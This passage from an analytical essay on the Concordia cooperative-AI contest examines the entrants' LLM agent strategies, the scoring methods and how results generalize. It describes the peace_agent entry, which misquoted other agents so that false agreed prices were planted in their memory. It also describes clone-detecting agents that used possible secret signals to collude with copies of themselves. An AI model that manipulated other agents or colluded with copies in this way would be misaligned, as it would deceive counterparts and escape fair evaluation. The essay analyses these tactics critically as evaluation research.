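Smith and colleagues don't say which scores the organisers compared to decide a win in the final. If the organisers compared two agents that had each played the same role with the same partners, an agent lost nothing by helping its partner. If they compared agents playing in the same game, the game became a contest of pure conflict. For example, if a crate worth 8 coins to the buyer and 5 to the seller sells for 6, the seller gains 1 coin and the buyer gains 2. The seller would therefore lose the comparison by making a profitable deal and draw it by refusing. In the survey after the contest, some entrants complained that the Elo scores didn't always match their intuitive idea of cooperation.

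The published results of the final include only ratings and ranks, not the agents' average returns. One of the six finalists would have come first whether the finalists usually reached good deals with one another or mostly failed to, so the results can't show which happened.

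## The entrants' strategies and what set the stronger ones apart

Every agent in the contest ran on the same small model, so the agents differed only in their scaffolds. Smith and colleagues print statements of at most a few sentences in which the designers explain their main ideas. These leave out the wording of the prompts and rarely include how an agent weighed one consideration against another. Smith's *Competition Overview and Invited Team Talks* lists a session on 15 December 2024 where teams could present their agents.

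### How the five finalists chose their actions

The winner, taehun_cgcal, tried to infer the characters' common ground while tracking its own expected profit. An announcement from the designer's research group, *Taehun Cha Wins the First Place from Concordia Contest @ Neurips 2024*, describes these as the two considerations behind each action.

Nadia's offer for the bicycle shows how they might combine. Her expected gains from offering £50, £60 and £70 were £9, £12 and £8. The model might also rate each offer from 0 to 10 by how well it serves the goal she shares with Tom, a sale that leaves them on good terms.

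| Nadia's offer | Expected gain (£) | Common ground | Sum | Sum with common ground counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | 9 | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| £60 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| £70 | 8 | 9 | 17 | 26 |

With equal weights, the agent offers £60, as it would if it counted only its own gain. If common ground counts double, it offers £70. The published descriptions don't give weights or confirm that the agent used numbers. It may have put both considerations into one prompt and left the model to balance them.

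The runner-up, fluffyagent_v16, first organised its scattered observations into a description of the world and the other agents. It then prompted the model to reason about that description as a "trusted advisor", using game theory and bounded rationality, the idea that people decide with limited information, time and attention. Finally, a custom component combined all this context to choose an action.

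In the pub example, where Ben tells Ana that her favourite pub has closed, the first stage might record that only Ben has reported the closure and that he prefers another pub. An adviser could then point out that Ana doesn't need to know whether he is telling the truth, because she gets 2 if she goes with him and at most 1 if she goes to her favourite alone. Asking the model for advice may also work better than asking it what Ana would do, because it directs the model to her interests instead of her personality.

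The loss-aversion agent, which came third, was based on an idea from behavioural economics. People tend to dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size. They also tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and take risks when they hope to escape a loss. The agent gave each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and chose the one with the lowest expected loss.

That rule doesn't reproduce the whole human pattern. Given a choice between a certain loss of 4 and an even chance of losing 9 or nothing, the agent would take the certain loss, because the gamble's expected loss is 4.5. A person might gamble in the hope of losing nothing. The rule's effect on cooperation also depends on what counts as a loss. In the strike example, a worker whose choice decides the result loses 2 in pay by striking but gives up 6 in higher wages by working. An agent that counts only the lost pay would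 work, while one that also counts the missed wage increase would strike.

super_agent combined a fixed aversion to risk with theory of mind, which means reasoning about what others believe, want and feel. It considered each character's personality and state of mind, then adapted its cautious strategy to the scenario. With the Stag Hunt payoffs used earlier, cooperating earns 4 or 0, depending on the partner, and refusing earns 2. If the partner will cooperate with probability 0.6, cooperating earns 2.4 on average, which is better than 2. But a cautious agent that values each payoff by its square root compares 0.6 × √4 = 1.2 with √2 ≈ 1.41, and refuses. It needs a probability above about 0.71 before it will cooperate. Such caution protects an agent from broken promises but costs it some good partnerships.

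The in2ai_megamind agent switched between several "expert" personalities because its designers had observed that no single strategy suits every interaction. It used what had happened so far to pick the best personality for countering its opponents, then tried to maximise both its immediate reward and its long-term results. A firm personality might do well with a generous merchant, while a stubborn one might call for patience, and the agent has to work out which kind it has met from a few remarks. If the personalities suited the organisers' background players better than other teams' agents, that would help explain the agent's drop in the final.

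### Recognising copies

In resident mode, copies of the focal agent play most of the characters, and two teams designed their agents to recognise this. Secret AIgent added features to a baseline agent, including a mechanism for detecting clones so that identical agents would cooperate. Its designers also chose its personality traits using evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a set of candidates and keeps the best. Sherlock looked for other copies of itself, which its designers called potential colluders, and switched strategy depending on whether any were present.

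The statements don't describe how either agent recognised its copies. A scaffold could, for example, begin its first remark with an unusual greeting and treat anyone else who used the greeting as a copy. The signal would fail whenever the game master left the greeting out of its summary.

An agent that cooperates by recognising copies of itself avoids the problem of trusting strangers, which the contest was about, because its designer already knows how a copy will behave. An agent that passes the resident tests this way, with a secret signal, might still be unable to tell a reliable partner from an unreliable one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's definition of cooperative intelligence also requires diverse partners, and identical copies add no diversity.

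However, MIT CBMM's announcement asked for agents that could cooperate with one another in groups that also contained strangers, so cooperation between copies was part of the task. Such cooperation could also be useful outside the contest if many customers of one company used the same bargaining agent. An agent can recognise its copies without treating others badly. The problem arises when it cooperates only with its copies, as the best-paid worker in the strike example did.

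A tester could check for this by replacing the copies with agents that behave the same way but write differently. An agent that cooperates with reliable partners should do about as well as before, while one that depends on a signal should do worse.

Neither agent that used copy detection did well. Before the final, Secret AIgent ranked 20th by Elo and Sherlock 23rd, both below the organisers' rational agent. The detection may not have worked on such a small model, or the rest of each design may have been weak.

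### Misquoting other agents

The peace_agent entry used what its designers called an adversarial strategy. It repeated some of other agents' stated actions back to them in altered form, exploiting weaknesses in how language models learn from the text in their prompts. If Tom had said he might accept £75, such an agent could reply, "Since you're happy with £60, I'll fetch the money." Tom's components might later retrieve that remark from his memory and treat £60 as a price he had agreed to.

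The designers described the contest as zero-sum. That fits the ranking, in which one team can rise only if another falls, but not the scenarios. No agent called peace_agent appears in the published rankings, so it isn't clear how well the strategy worked.

The strategy exposes a weakness in scoring agents by outcomes. Nadia gets the same score for a £60 sale whether she persuaded Tom or confused him.

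### Similar ideas, different results

Each of the six highest-rated agents in the held-out stage had a step for reasoning about payoffs, risks or strategy. The sixth, larg_best_option_agent, chose the action that reduced or avoided risk while fitting its current goals. The eighth-place agent calculated the value of its actions with a Python function.

Concordia's original agents chose actions mainly by asking what someone like them would do. The organisers' beginners' notebook took its name from March and Olsen's three questions. The leading entrants put more weight on consequences, which makes sense in a contest scored on outcomes. J7_se7en, which came last, imitated human reasoning by asking layers of questions about emotions, social standing and group dynamics, although one layer concerned risk.

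This pattern is only suggestive, because it is easy to find something the leaders share once the results are known. Similar ideas also appeared much lower in the ranking. Places in this table are based on Elo ratings before the final.

| Idea | Higher-placed agent | Lower-placed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid losses | Loss-aversion agent (5th) | dinesh_agent_v8_loss_aversion (joint 17th) |
| Reason about other agents' minds | super_agent (3rd) | synthetic_tom (10th) |
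| Use game theory in prompts | fluffyagent_v16 (2nd) | Secret AIgent (20th) |
| Change strategy to suit the partners | in2ai_megamind (1st) | Sherlock (23rd) |
| Balance personal and shared interests | taehun_cgcal (4th) | Omniscient Observer Agent (19th) |

The pairs are not exact matches. The idea behind the lower-placed loss-aversion agent is known only from its name. The agent synthetic_tom inferred the rules of the game as well as the other players' goals and beliefs, and the Omniscient Observer Agent treated each scenario as a story seen by an all-knowing narrator. Still, if the general idea decided an agent's success, the agents in each pair should have finished closer together. How each team carried out its idea must have mattered too, along with luck.

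Smith and colleagues sort the designs into four groups: socially intelligent and strategic, cooperative and collaborative, focused on architecture, and driven by risks or values. They give the winner's approach as an example of the cooperative group and the loss-aversion agent as an example of the last. The groups overlap, since super_agent both reasoned about other minds and avoided risk. Readers therefore can't use them to tell which approach worked best.

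### What made scenarios hard

Smith and colleagues also looked for the kinds of scenario that were hard for agents regardless of design. They fitted a hierarchical regression to estimate how much each scenario tag, such as persuasion, raises or lowers the expected score. This kind of regression estimates a tag's effect on each agent together with its average effect on all agents, and moves uncertain individual estimates towards the average. For instance, if scores typically fall by 15 points in scenarios tagged persuasion but one agent's fall by 40 in a handful of runs, the model might estimate a fall of 25 for that agent, since part of the difference is probably luck. It also allows for the possibility that an agent that struggles with one tag is more likely to struggle with another.

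Five tags (persuasion, convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour, and coordination) each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. These are large effects, given that the average score was about 43 per cent. Smith and colleagues think such effects are to be expected if the contest was testing the abilities it aimed to test.

The regression can separate a tag's effect from a substrate's only if the tag applies to some of that substrate's scenarios but not others. The published table lists tags by substrate. If every scenario had all the tags listed for its substrate, there would be only five combinations of tags. The regression would then have to estimate nine numbers (eight tag effects and an overall level) from five average scores, so many different answers would fit equally well.

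The results suggest that the tags varied within substrates. Coordination is among the five tags with large negative effects, but hidden information and social networks, the other two tags specific to *Pub Coordination*, are not. If the three tags had always appeared together, the regression could not have distinguished them and should have given them about the same effect. The published table therefore probably combines the tags of all the scenarios in each substrate. The contest's public code would show whether it does.

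Even if the tags varied, 14 scenarios are very few for estimating nine numbers. Testing more agents makes each scenario's average score more precise, but it doesn't add scenarios. A tag may also coincide with another difficulty. If the scenarios that required persuasion had more uncooperative background players, or maximum scores that nobody could reach, the estimated effect of persuasion would include those difficulties.

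The forum post *why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* raises the broader problem that cooperativeness is hard to distinguish from general reasoning ability in complex scenarios. A scene with many characters and several kinds of decision may need more tags, and it may also be harder for a small model to follow. Low scores in such a scene don't necessarily mean that the agents were bad at persuasion.

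### Inferring abilities from scores

When a task requires several abilities, failing it doesn't show which one an agent lacks. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, give the example of an agent looking for a reward behind one of three walls. The agent has to understand that the hidden reward still exists, remember which wall hides it, and find a way there. If it fails but does well in other tasks that need memory and navigation, it probably has trouble understanding that hidden objects still exist.

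Their method, called a Measurement Layout, turns this reasoning into a Bayesian model. The researcher specifies how a task's demands and an agent's abilities combine to affect its performance, and the model works backwards from the scores to the agent's probable abilities. Burden and colleagues applied it to 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, an earlier competition in which agents searched a simulated arena for rewards. Leaving out a term for noise, their model was:

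chance of success = navigation performance × visual performance

Each factor lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the more the agent's ability exceeds the task's demand. The demand on navigation depends largely on how far away the reward is, and the demand on vision depends on how small it is. Burden and colleagues multiply the factors because good navigation doesn't help an agent that can't see the reward.

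An agent with factors of 0.9 and 0.5 succeeds 45 per cent of the time, and so does an agent with 0.5 and 0.9. To tell them apart, a tester needs some tasks with large, distant rewards and others with small, nearby ones. The 69 tasks in the study varied the reward's distance and size by measured amounts. Burden and colleagues write that a set of tests must "jointly control for alternative explanations" for the inferred abilities to be accurate.

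Smith and colleagues used the method with much cruder information. The contest's tags record only whether a scenario requires a skill such as persuasion, not how much of it, and Burden and colleagues had criticised evaluations that simply sort tasks into categories like this. The contest's version of the model also included the substrate and whether the agent was in resident or visitor mode.

According to this model, persuasion was the main ability separating the top agents from the rational agent, while the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The persuasion finding is less informative than it sounds because the tag appears in four of the five substrates, so an agent that does well almost everywhere may seem persuasive whatever the reason. For example, if a scaffold helped the model keep better track of the game master's messages, the agent could score higher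 in all four without making better arguments.

The choice of tags makes the profiles harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues kept only tags that correlated with lower scores, so that each one would represent a difficulty. But if eight tags had been assigned at random, about half would be expected to correlate with lower scores by chance, and the method would have kept those too and treated them as demands on the agents' abilities.

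Smith and colleagues also limited the published profiles to agents for which the model had an R² of at least 0.35 on test data, meaning that its total squared error was at least 35 per cent smaller than if it had always guessed the average score. For some agents, every model they tried predicted worse than the agent's own average from the training data. The findings about abilities therefore describe only the agents whose results fitted the model, though the filter is reasonable because a profile that can't predict an agent's scores explains little.

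In the same tests, the Measurement Layout predicted scores about as well as ordinary linear regression and less well than XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. All three did better overall than guessing each agent's average. Smith and colleagues take this as evidence that the tags, substrates and modes capture something real, but the substrates alone might explain it. A model fitted to an agent's low scores in *State Formation* can predict more low scores there without using the persuasion tag. Comparing predictions made with and without the tags would show whether the tags improve them.

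### Transcripts and the entrants' survey

Smith and colleagues had a language model read the agents' code and logs to find out how the agents behaved. The model summarised the strategy in an agent's code and judged whether the agent's actions followed that strategy. It also described the agent's negotiating style in three to five sentences and rated ten traits, including fairness, empathy and consistency, from 1 to 5.

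The common failures were losing sight of the task, making selfish decisions and failing to stick to a goal. Some agents did not behave as their designers intended. A language model rated the agents' traits from their conversations, and agents with higher ratings tended to earn higher returns. But the conversations could reveal how a deal had turned out, and a successful deal may make an agent seem fairer and more consistent, so the ratings may partly reflect the returns.

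The published summaries also tend to be generous. Ivy Mossheart, a fruit merchant, failed to reach a deal, yet her summary credits her with strong interpersonal skills. Maeve Parsnipvale's summary praises her "pragmatic agreement" but doesn't mention that she had offered to sell her bruised apples for less than she said she had paid for them.

These findings fit the entrants' complaint that their agents often said one thing and did another. All 20 teams that answered the survey had studied logs or replays of their agents. Some teams tried to improve the model's reasoning by having it work through a problem step by step, or by generating several answers and comparing them.

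This unreliability may help explain why cautious agents did well. In the Stag Hunt above, even an agent trying only to maximize its average payoff should cooperate only if its partner will cooperate more than half the time. If partners kept their promises 45 per cent of the time, an agent that trusted them and cooperated would average 0.45 × 4 = 1.8, less than the 2 it could get by refusing. The contest report doesn't give figures for how often agents kept their promises, so this is only a possible explanation.

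In the survey, entrants also rated their own skills. The correlations below are between those ratings and final rank. First place is rank 1, so a negative correlation means that entrants who rated their skill higher tended to finish closer to the top.

| Self-rated skill | Correlation with final rank |
|---|---|
| Open-source codebases | −0.95 |
| Coding or programming | −0.81 |
| Academic research | −0.32 |
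| Machine learning | −0.10 |
| Game theory | +0.20 |
| Working with language models | +0.48 |

Good programmers plausibly had an advantage, since entrants had to work with a large codebase that was still changing. But a correlation of −0.95 is suspiciously strong. It would mean that a self-rating accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in rank, with very little due to ideas or luck.

One possible reason is that the organisers averaged the ranks of everyone with the same self-rating before calculating the correlation, which removes most of the differences between individual teams. If there were only five levels of skill, even a correlation of −0.81 would not be statistically significant. The last row of the table is another reason for caution, because experience with language models is unlikely to have made people worse at building these agents.

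Teams that tried other core ideas before settling on one had an average rank of 10.4, compared with 22.0 for those that didn't. If the 20 teams were typical of all the submissions, whose average rank was 13.4, only about five of them didn't try other ideas. Those teams may also have started late or had less time. Teams that spent 11 to 50 per cent of their time debugging did better than those that spent 10 per cent or less, or over 75 per cent, but a team whose agent keeps failing will spend more time fixing it.

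### Testing the parts of an agent

Researchers can find out which parts of a design matter by removing one at a time and measuring the change, a method called ablation. Park and colleagues did this when they switched off their characters' reflections, plans and memory. Smith and colleagues report no such tests of the contest's agents, so readers can't tell how much the winner's search for common ground and its attention to profit each contributed to its win.

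In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) tested components of other Concordia agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In their first study, an agent saw someone behave selfishly and could pay $2 to take $6 away from that person. A second agent, the chooser, then decided how much money to send to the first. The experimenters tripled this money, and the first agent decided how much to return. In the original experiment with people, choosers sent more to those who had punished selfishness.

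The simplest agents punished every time. Giving them different personalities produced some variation, but choosers still sent about the same amount to punishers and non-punishers. When Cross and colleagues added a step for considering the other agent's state of mind, choosers sent 22 per cent more to punishers than to non-punishers. The extra trust was justified, because punishers did return a larger share.

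The second study was about contributions to a group fund. Agents with personalities and the extra step reproduced three of the six patterns that Cross and colleagues were looking for. People had contributed more when the group could vote to exclude someone than when they could only gossip, and the agents reproduced this difference only after Cross and colleagues added a prompt about maximising long-term earnings.

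These results make it plausible that thinking about other minds and future profits changed how the contest's agents treated their partners. They don't show that either kind of thinking raised an agent's score, because Cross and colleagues measured how closely their agents resembled people. Those agents also ran on a much stronger model than Gemma 2 9B.

Smith and colleagues supplied the entrants' code with their paper, so a researcher could run taehun_cgcal through the same 14 scenarios with and without its search for common ground. If both versions scored about the same over many runs, the search probably did not explain the agent's results in those scenarios. Repeating the comparison in cross-play with the other finalists would test whether the search helped the agent win the final.

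## What generalization means when the test is in natural language

A designer may know exactly which parts of a scaffold raised an agent's score and still not know how the agent would do in situations unlike the contest's. Smith and colleagues present the contest as a test of generalization, the ability to perform well in cases that played no part in an agent's development. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

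1. The final scenarios were new to the agents.
2. The other players were unfamiliar.
3. An agent could do well only by using cooperative skills that carry over from one situation to another.
4. A good score therefore shows that an agent can cooperate with new partners in new situations.

Premise 3 requires scenarios that reward cooperation, and the strike example showed that a scenario can fail to do so with the wrong partners. Premises 1 and 2 are harder to establish when the players run on a language model, even though they sound like plain facts about how the organisers ran the contest.

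### New to the designer, familiar to the model

A Melting Pot agent learned only from the games it trained on, so researchers could tell what experience it had before a test. Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, was trained on text that almost certainly included news reports about strikes, advice on haggling and many explanations of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Smith and colleagues compare the contest's two phases to the split between training and test data in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples and then faces new ones. The comparison fits the scaffolds, meaning the code and prompts around the model, because entrants changed these between submissions. It doesn't fit the model itself, because its parameters stayed the same. Holding scenarios back therefore tested whether the entrants' design choices carried over to new cases, but it couldn't test whether the model had already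 read about such cases.

For some purposes, such as settling a company's disputes, it doesn't matter whether an agent's skill comes from prior reading. It matters more for predicting what the agent will do in an unusual case. If the agent does well by recognising a familiar story and acting as people in such stories usually do, it may fail when the usual behaviour is a mistake.

In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) describe a pilot experiment in which the incentives did not match the story. They ran 540 agents on three models, in groups of four that drew on a shared stock over eight periods. In one condition, each agent started with a reserve of 50, added whatever it withdrew, lost 20 per period and dropped out if the reserve reached zero. An agent needed to withdraw about 13.75 per period on average to survive, since 50 + 8 × 13.75 − 8 × 20 = 0.

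The code granted every withdrawal in full, and no agent's withdrawals affected another agent's reserve, but the story suggested that greedy withdrawals would harm everyone. Taking more was safe, yet between 22 and 32 per cent of the agents went insolvent, depending on the model. Those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew 13.4 on average, slightly too little to survive. Downes and colleagues suggest that the agents followed a familiar story about restraint instead of responding to the actual payoffs. They admit that their environment contained no real dilemma, which makes the result suggestive at best. An agent that believed the story also had some reason to hold back.

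The habit of cooperating may come from the training text, though researchers usually attribute it to the later training that makes chat models helpful. Downes and colleagues cite an experiment by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos in which Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, had a stronger tendency to cooperate before that later training than after it. The experiment covered only one pair of models and one game, so it doesn't settle where the habit comes from in general.

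### Four ways for a situation to be new

Situations can differ in wording, incentives, the strategies of the people involved, or the kind of social problem they pose. An agent may handle some of these changes but not others.

| What is new | Example, starting from the invented strike | Did it change between the contest's two phases? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and setting | The factory becomes a port, with the same pay and the same number of strikers needed | Yes: the organisers changed the time and place |
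| Incentives | The strike needs seven workers to succeed instead of four | Partly: the organisers changed the number of players |
| Partners' strategies | The other workers strike only if someone else goes first | Yes: the organisers used new background players, some of whom offered no chance to cooperate |
| Social situation | Siblings have to divide an inheritance | No: both phases used the same five substrates |

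Changing the number of players affects the incentives more in some substrates than in others. A third merchant in *Haggling* can give a buyer another seller to deal with, which can change what counts as a good offer. But adding a fifth friend in *Pub Coordination* may have little effect on the incentives.

The contest therefore mainly tested how well agents cope with new settings and new partners. Smith and colleagues conclude that few agents "generalize effectively across structurally diverse and socially distinct environments". The five substrates differ in structure, but entrants had practised on all of them. An agent that does well in all five has shown breadth, but the result does not show how it would do in a sixth that entrants had never practised on.

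It is also hardest to create a social situation that is new to a language model. No entrant practised dividing an inheritance in the contest, but language models are trained on text such as novels, advice columns and court reports, which describe many such disputes.

### The same game in different words

In game theory, two situations are the same game if the players have the same options and payoffs, even if the story differs. Language models often play the same game differently when the story changes. Lorè and Heydari (2023) found in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* that GPT-4 and Llama 2 adjusted their choices to both a game's structure and its context.

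Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured such effects in newer models in *GT-HarmBench*. They had a language model turn a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 two-player stories, such as one about rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons, and gave the stories to 15 models. In stories with the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of the same model both cooperated 47 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers removed the story and showed only the payoffs, the models defected about 91 per cent of the time.

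Adding the payoffs to the story reduced the share of outcomes with the highest total welfare by an average of 10.6 percentage points in Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken scenarios. The share fell by 15 to 30 points for several models, including the GPT-5 family. It hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and it rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

These versions are the same game only if the payoffs capture everything that matters. A story about autonomous weapons mentions accidental escalation, and a model might reasonably give that risk more weight than the payoffs do. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) avoids this objection by rescaling the payoffs of one repeated game, which leaves the game formally unchanged. The five models in the study still changed how often they cooperated and their sequences of actions.

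The language of the prompt can also affect cooperation. In a public goods game, players decide how much to put into a common fund, and the experimenter multiplies the total and divides it equally. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) compares English and Vietnamese versions of the game on three models. Cooperation started at roughly 40 to 60 per cent in both languages but collapsed faster in Vietnamese. In both, the models cooperated more when the multiplier was higher, so they responded to the incentives as well as the language. Each model had only six to ten runs.

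*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) is the main evidence on the other side. It retold a public goods game as a community project without changing the rules. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 93.5 per cent of its tokens in the original version and 94.0 per cent in the retelling. The paper concludes that the story made no significant difference to the models' core behaviour. But the share of free riders among agents running on OpenAI's o1-mini fell from 69.3 to 45.7 per cent, a large change, though o1-mini remained much less cooperative than Llama.

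A new time and place could therefore have raised or lowered an agent's contest score even if its understanding of cooperation stayed the same. The library that made Matyas and colleagues' agents behave like academics was such a detail. A tester can average out these effects by writing each scenario in several ways, but 14 held-out scenarios spread over five substrates leave little room for that.

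### Partners that run on the same model

The Cooperative AI Foundation said in its call for entries that agents would meet both familiar and unfamiliar populations. Even the unfamiliar players probably ran on Gemma 2 9B, as every agent in the final did. Agents with different scaffolds can still share the model's tendencies, such as choosing round prices, which can help them coordinate.

Suppose two merchants must name the same price, either 5, 6 or 7 coins, without talking. If each chooses 6 with probability 0.8 and the other prices with probability 0.1 each, they match 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66 per cent of the time. If the second merchant instead runs on a model that favours 5 just as strongly, they match only 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 17 per cent of the time, although each is as predictable as before.

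Cobben and colleagues found a real habit of this kind. In 180 of their scenarios, the two players had to choose the same option without communicating. Random choices would match half the time, but copies of the same model matched 85 per cent of the time when the payoffs were shown. Many models tended to pick whichever option came first. When the researchers shuffled the options, the match rate fell by 10.5 percentage points, so about three tenths of the models' advantage over chance came from the order of the options.

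Cobben and colleagues found that, across all their games, pairs of different models did 6 points worse on average than pairs of copies of the same model. The most cooperative models accounted for most of the drop, as one would expect if the other models sometimes took advantage of them.

Different language models can sometimes cooperate without serious trouble. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tests language models on Hanabi, a card game in which players share a score. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini agents averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini agents averaged 11.3. Teams of one Grok 3 Mini agent and one to four o4-mini agents scored between the two. In earlier research, agents trained by reinforcement learning did much worse with unfamiliar partners than with the partners they had trained with. The Hanabi evidence is preliminary and comes from a game in which players have no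 conflict of interest. It is consistent with the idea that language models rely on conventions common in human writing, whereas agents trained from scratch invent private ones.

A population of agents running on one model may also be less varied than it looks. After the main part of their experiment, Downes and colleagues asked each agent how much it would withdraw for every possible level of withdrawal by the others. On each model, 92 to 100 per cent of the agents gave answers of the same cooperative type. In comparable tests of people, about 30 per cent are free riders, though those results come from a different game. The contest's organisers wrote the strategies for its background players, which should have made those players more varied than the agents in this experiment.

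Results from one model may not carry over to another. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares several models in a repeated dilemma among players on a network and concludes that researchers can't treat them as interchangeable. The contest's agents met new strategies, but there is no evidence on how they would have dealt with a partner running on a different model. Their scores might have been lower without shared habits, or higher if the partner's model was more capable and so less likely to forget what it had promised.

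### Why scores fell in the final evaluation

Several entrants reported that their agents scored much higher in the development phase than on the held-out scenarios. Smith and colleagues give no figures for the drop. They suggest that it may have occurred because designers adapted their agents too closely to the public scenarios (overfitting), not because of a basic limit on how well language models can cooperate.

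Overfitting is plausible because teams could keep adjusting their agents to the public scenarios, which gave them no reason to make an agent wary of bad partners.

Chance could have produced a drop without any overfitting of this kind. Suppose a team submits 20 equally good versions whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the 20 scores will, on average, be about 0.09 above the agents' true level, so if the team enters that version, it should expect its score to fall by about 0.09. Teams whose scores fell may also have been more likely to mention the change than teams whose scores rose.

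Scores may also have fallen because the organisers changed the evaluation model during the contest. The change would have lowered scores if the earlier model was more capable or better suited to entrants' prompts, but it could explain a fall only for teams whose best scores came before it. Smith and colleagues don't name the earlier model or say when it was replaced, so it isn't clear whether the change should have raised or lowered scores. The Cooperative AI Foundation adds that the Concordia code kept changing while entrants were submitting agents, which could also have affected the scores.

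The final test may have been harder, because only the evaluation phase included uncooperative populations. In the invented strike, with scores rescaled from a range of 6 to 14, a visitor's best choice scores 0.75 among three strikers and one refuser but only 0.25 among four workers who never strike. Even a perfect agent would have scored lower in the final test unless the organisers' scoring limits fully allowed for such differences.

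The reported drop is therefore weak evidence of overfitting. A fair comparison would run the final version of each agent, and the organisers' rational agent, many times on both sets of scenarios with the same model. Suppose a submission scored 0.60 on the public scenarios and 0.45 on the held-out ones, while the rational agent scored 0.50 and 0.42. The rational agent's drop of 0.08 would roughly measure how much harder the held-out scenarios were. Overfitting might explain the remaining 0.07 of the submission's 0.15 drop.

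### What language adds to a test

A test in natural language gives up some control over what is new to the agent, but it makes the same agent easier to test under different rules. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval* that researchers have to build or train a conventional agent for each set of rules, and that it is hard to define what "the same" agent would be if the rules change. Melting Pot's designers, for example, had to train new agents for each substrate. A language-model agent can read a description of the new rules and play at once, so researchers can compare its behaviour across many situations.

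Language also lets agents talk before they act, as Ella and Victoria did in *State Formation*. Talking doesn't always help, which is another reason to test it. Cobben and colleagues added several arrangements to their stories that were supposed to improve the outcome, including non-binding messages between players and binding agreements. In Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way, mutual crashes rose from 6 per cent of cases to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with agreements, because models that predicted the other side would swerve often went straight ahead.

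Language is also how assistants will deal with people and with one another in practice. A test that removed everything a model learned from its training text would be easier to interpret, but its results would be less informative about the systems people use.

### Newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of the contest's scenarios on a stronger model. Researchers have used Concordia with newer models, but for other purposes. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), for example, runs several models as government institutions and has a separate model judge their integrity.

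The best evidence on newer models and mixed motives comes from simpler games. Tewolde and colleagues tested six model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. They told every model to maximise its own points and tried every combination of models. All the models except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected in a single round with no help.

The researchers then added arrangements that give selfish players a reason to cooperate. In one, the same players meet repeatedly, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. Because no round is certain to be the last, a player who defects always risks losing a partner's future cooperation.

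The table below gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated 1,000 steps in which users gradually switched to the models that earned the most.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After users switch to successful models |
|---|---|---|
| Single round, no help | 0.07 | 0.02 |
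| Repeated rounds with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners each round, with their recent record | 0.32 | – |
| New partners each round, with a longer chain of records | 0.23 | – |
| A mediator that players can let decide for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The results for changing partners bear most directly on the contest. In theory, a partner's record can support cooperation just as well as repeated meetings, but the models made much less use of it. They even cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated with someone else than with one who had no record. The margins of error are wide, at about ±0.14 for both repeated rounds and new partners with a recent record, so the difference between these two conditions may be smaller than it looks.

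How selfish newer models seem depends on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always defected in Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games, but in Cobben and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma stories, two copies of it both cooperated 75 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 also defected in the first study and cooperated 59 per cent of the time in the second. The studies differed in their instructions as well as their wording, since only Tewolde and colleagues told the models to pursue their own points.

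Joel Leibo, who had helped to organise the contest, co-wrote *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* with Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026). According to Downes and colleagues, Willis's team found that newer models led to worse results for society when the agents put individual gain ahead of collective benefit.

A rerun of the contest on a newer model could therefore produce more cooperation or less. A stronger model should be better at following the scene and sticking to its plans, which Gemma 2 often failed to do. But a scaffold that reminds it to maximise profit might make it more likely to exploit a generous partner.

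### Changing one thing at a time

A stricter test would vary the wording, the incentives, the partners and the base model separately. In the invented strike example, as before, five workers earn 2 each on the first day unless they strike, and a strike needs four of them. The tester varies how much a successful strike raises pay on the next three days and what the other four workers do.

| Daily pay after a successful strike | The other four workers | Agent's pay if it strikes | Agent's pay if it works | Better choice |
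|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Three strike, one refuses | 12 | 8 | Strike |
| 4 | None strike | 6 | 8 | Work |
| 2.1 | Three strike, one refuses | 6.3 | 8 | Work |
| 2.1 | None strike | 6 | 8 | Work |

If a strike fails, daily pay stays at 2. In every row, the choice that pays the agent more also gives the five workers more in total, so the result doesn't depend on whether the tester cares about individual or group welfare. An agent that simply acts out a story about solidarity will strike in the third row, where the pay rise is too small to make up for the day's pay lost by striking.

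An agent that always works would be right in three of the four rows. To avoid rewarding this, the tester can give the first row as much weight as the other three together, so that always working and always striking both score 50 per cent.

To vary the wording, the tester retells each case with the same numbers. For instance, five households might have to decide whether to give up a day's harvest to repair a water pump, when the repair needs four households. Several retellings would be better than one, since any single story may contain a detail that misleads the model.

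The base model needs two changes, because it affects both the agent and its partners. With two models, A and B, there are four pairings. Suppose the agent scores as follows:

| Agent's model | Partners on model A | Partners on model B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 52% |
| B | 68% | 72% |

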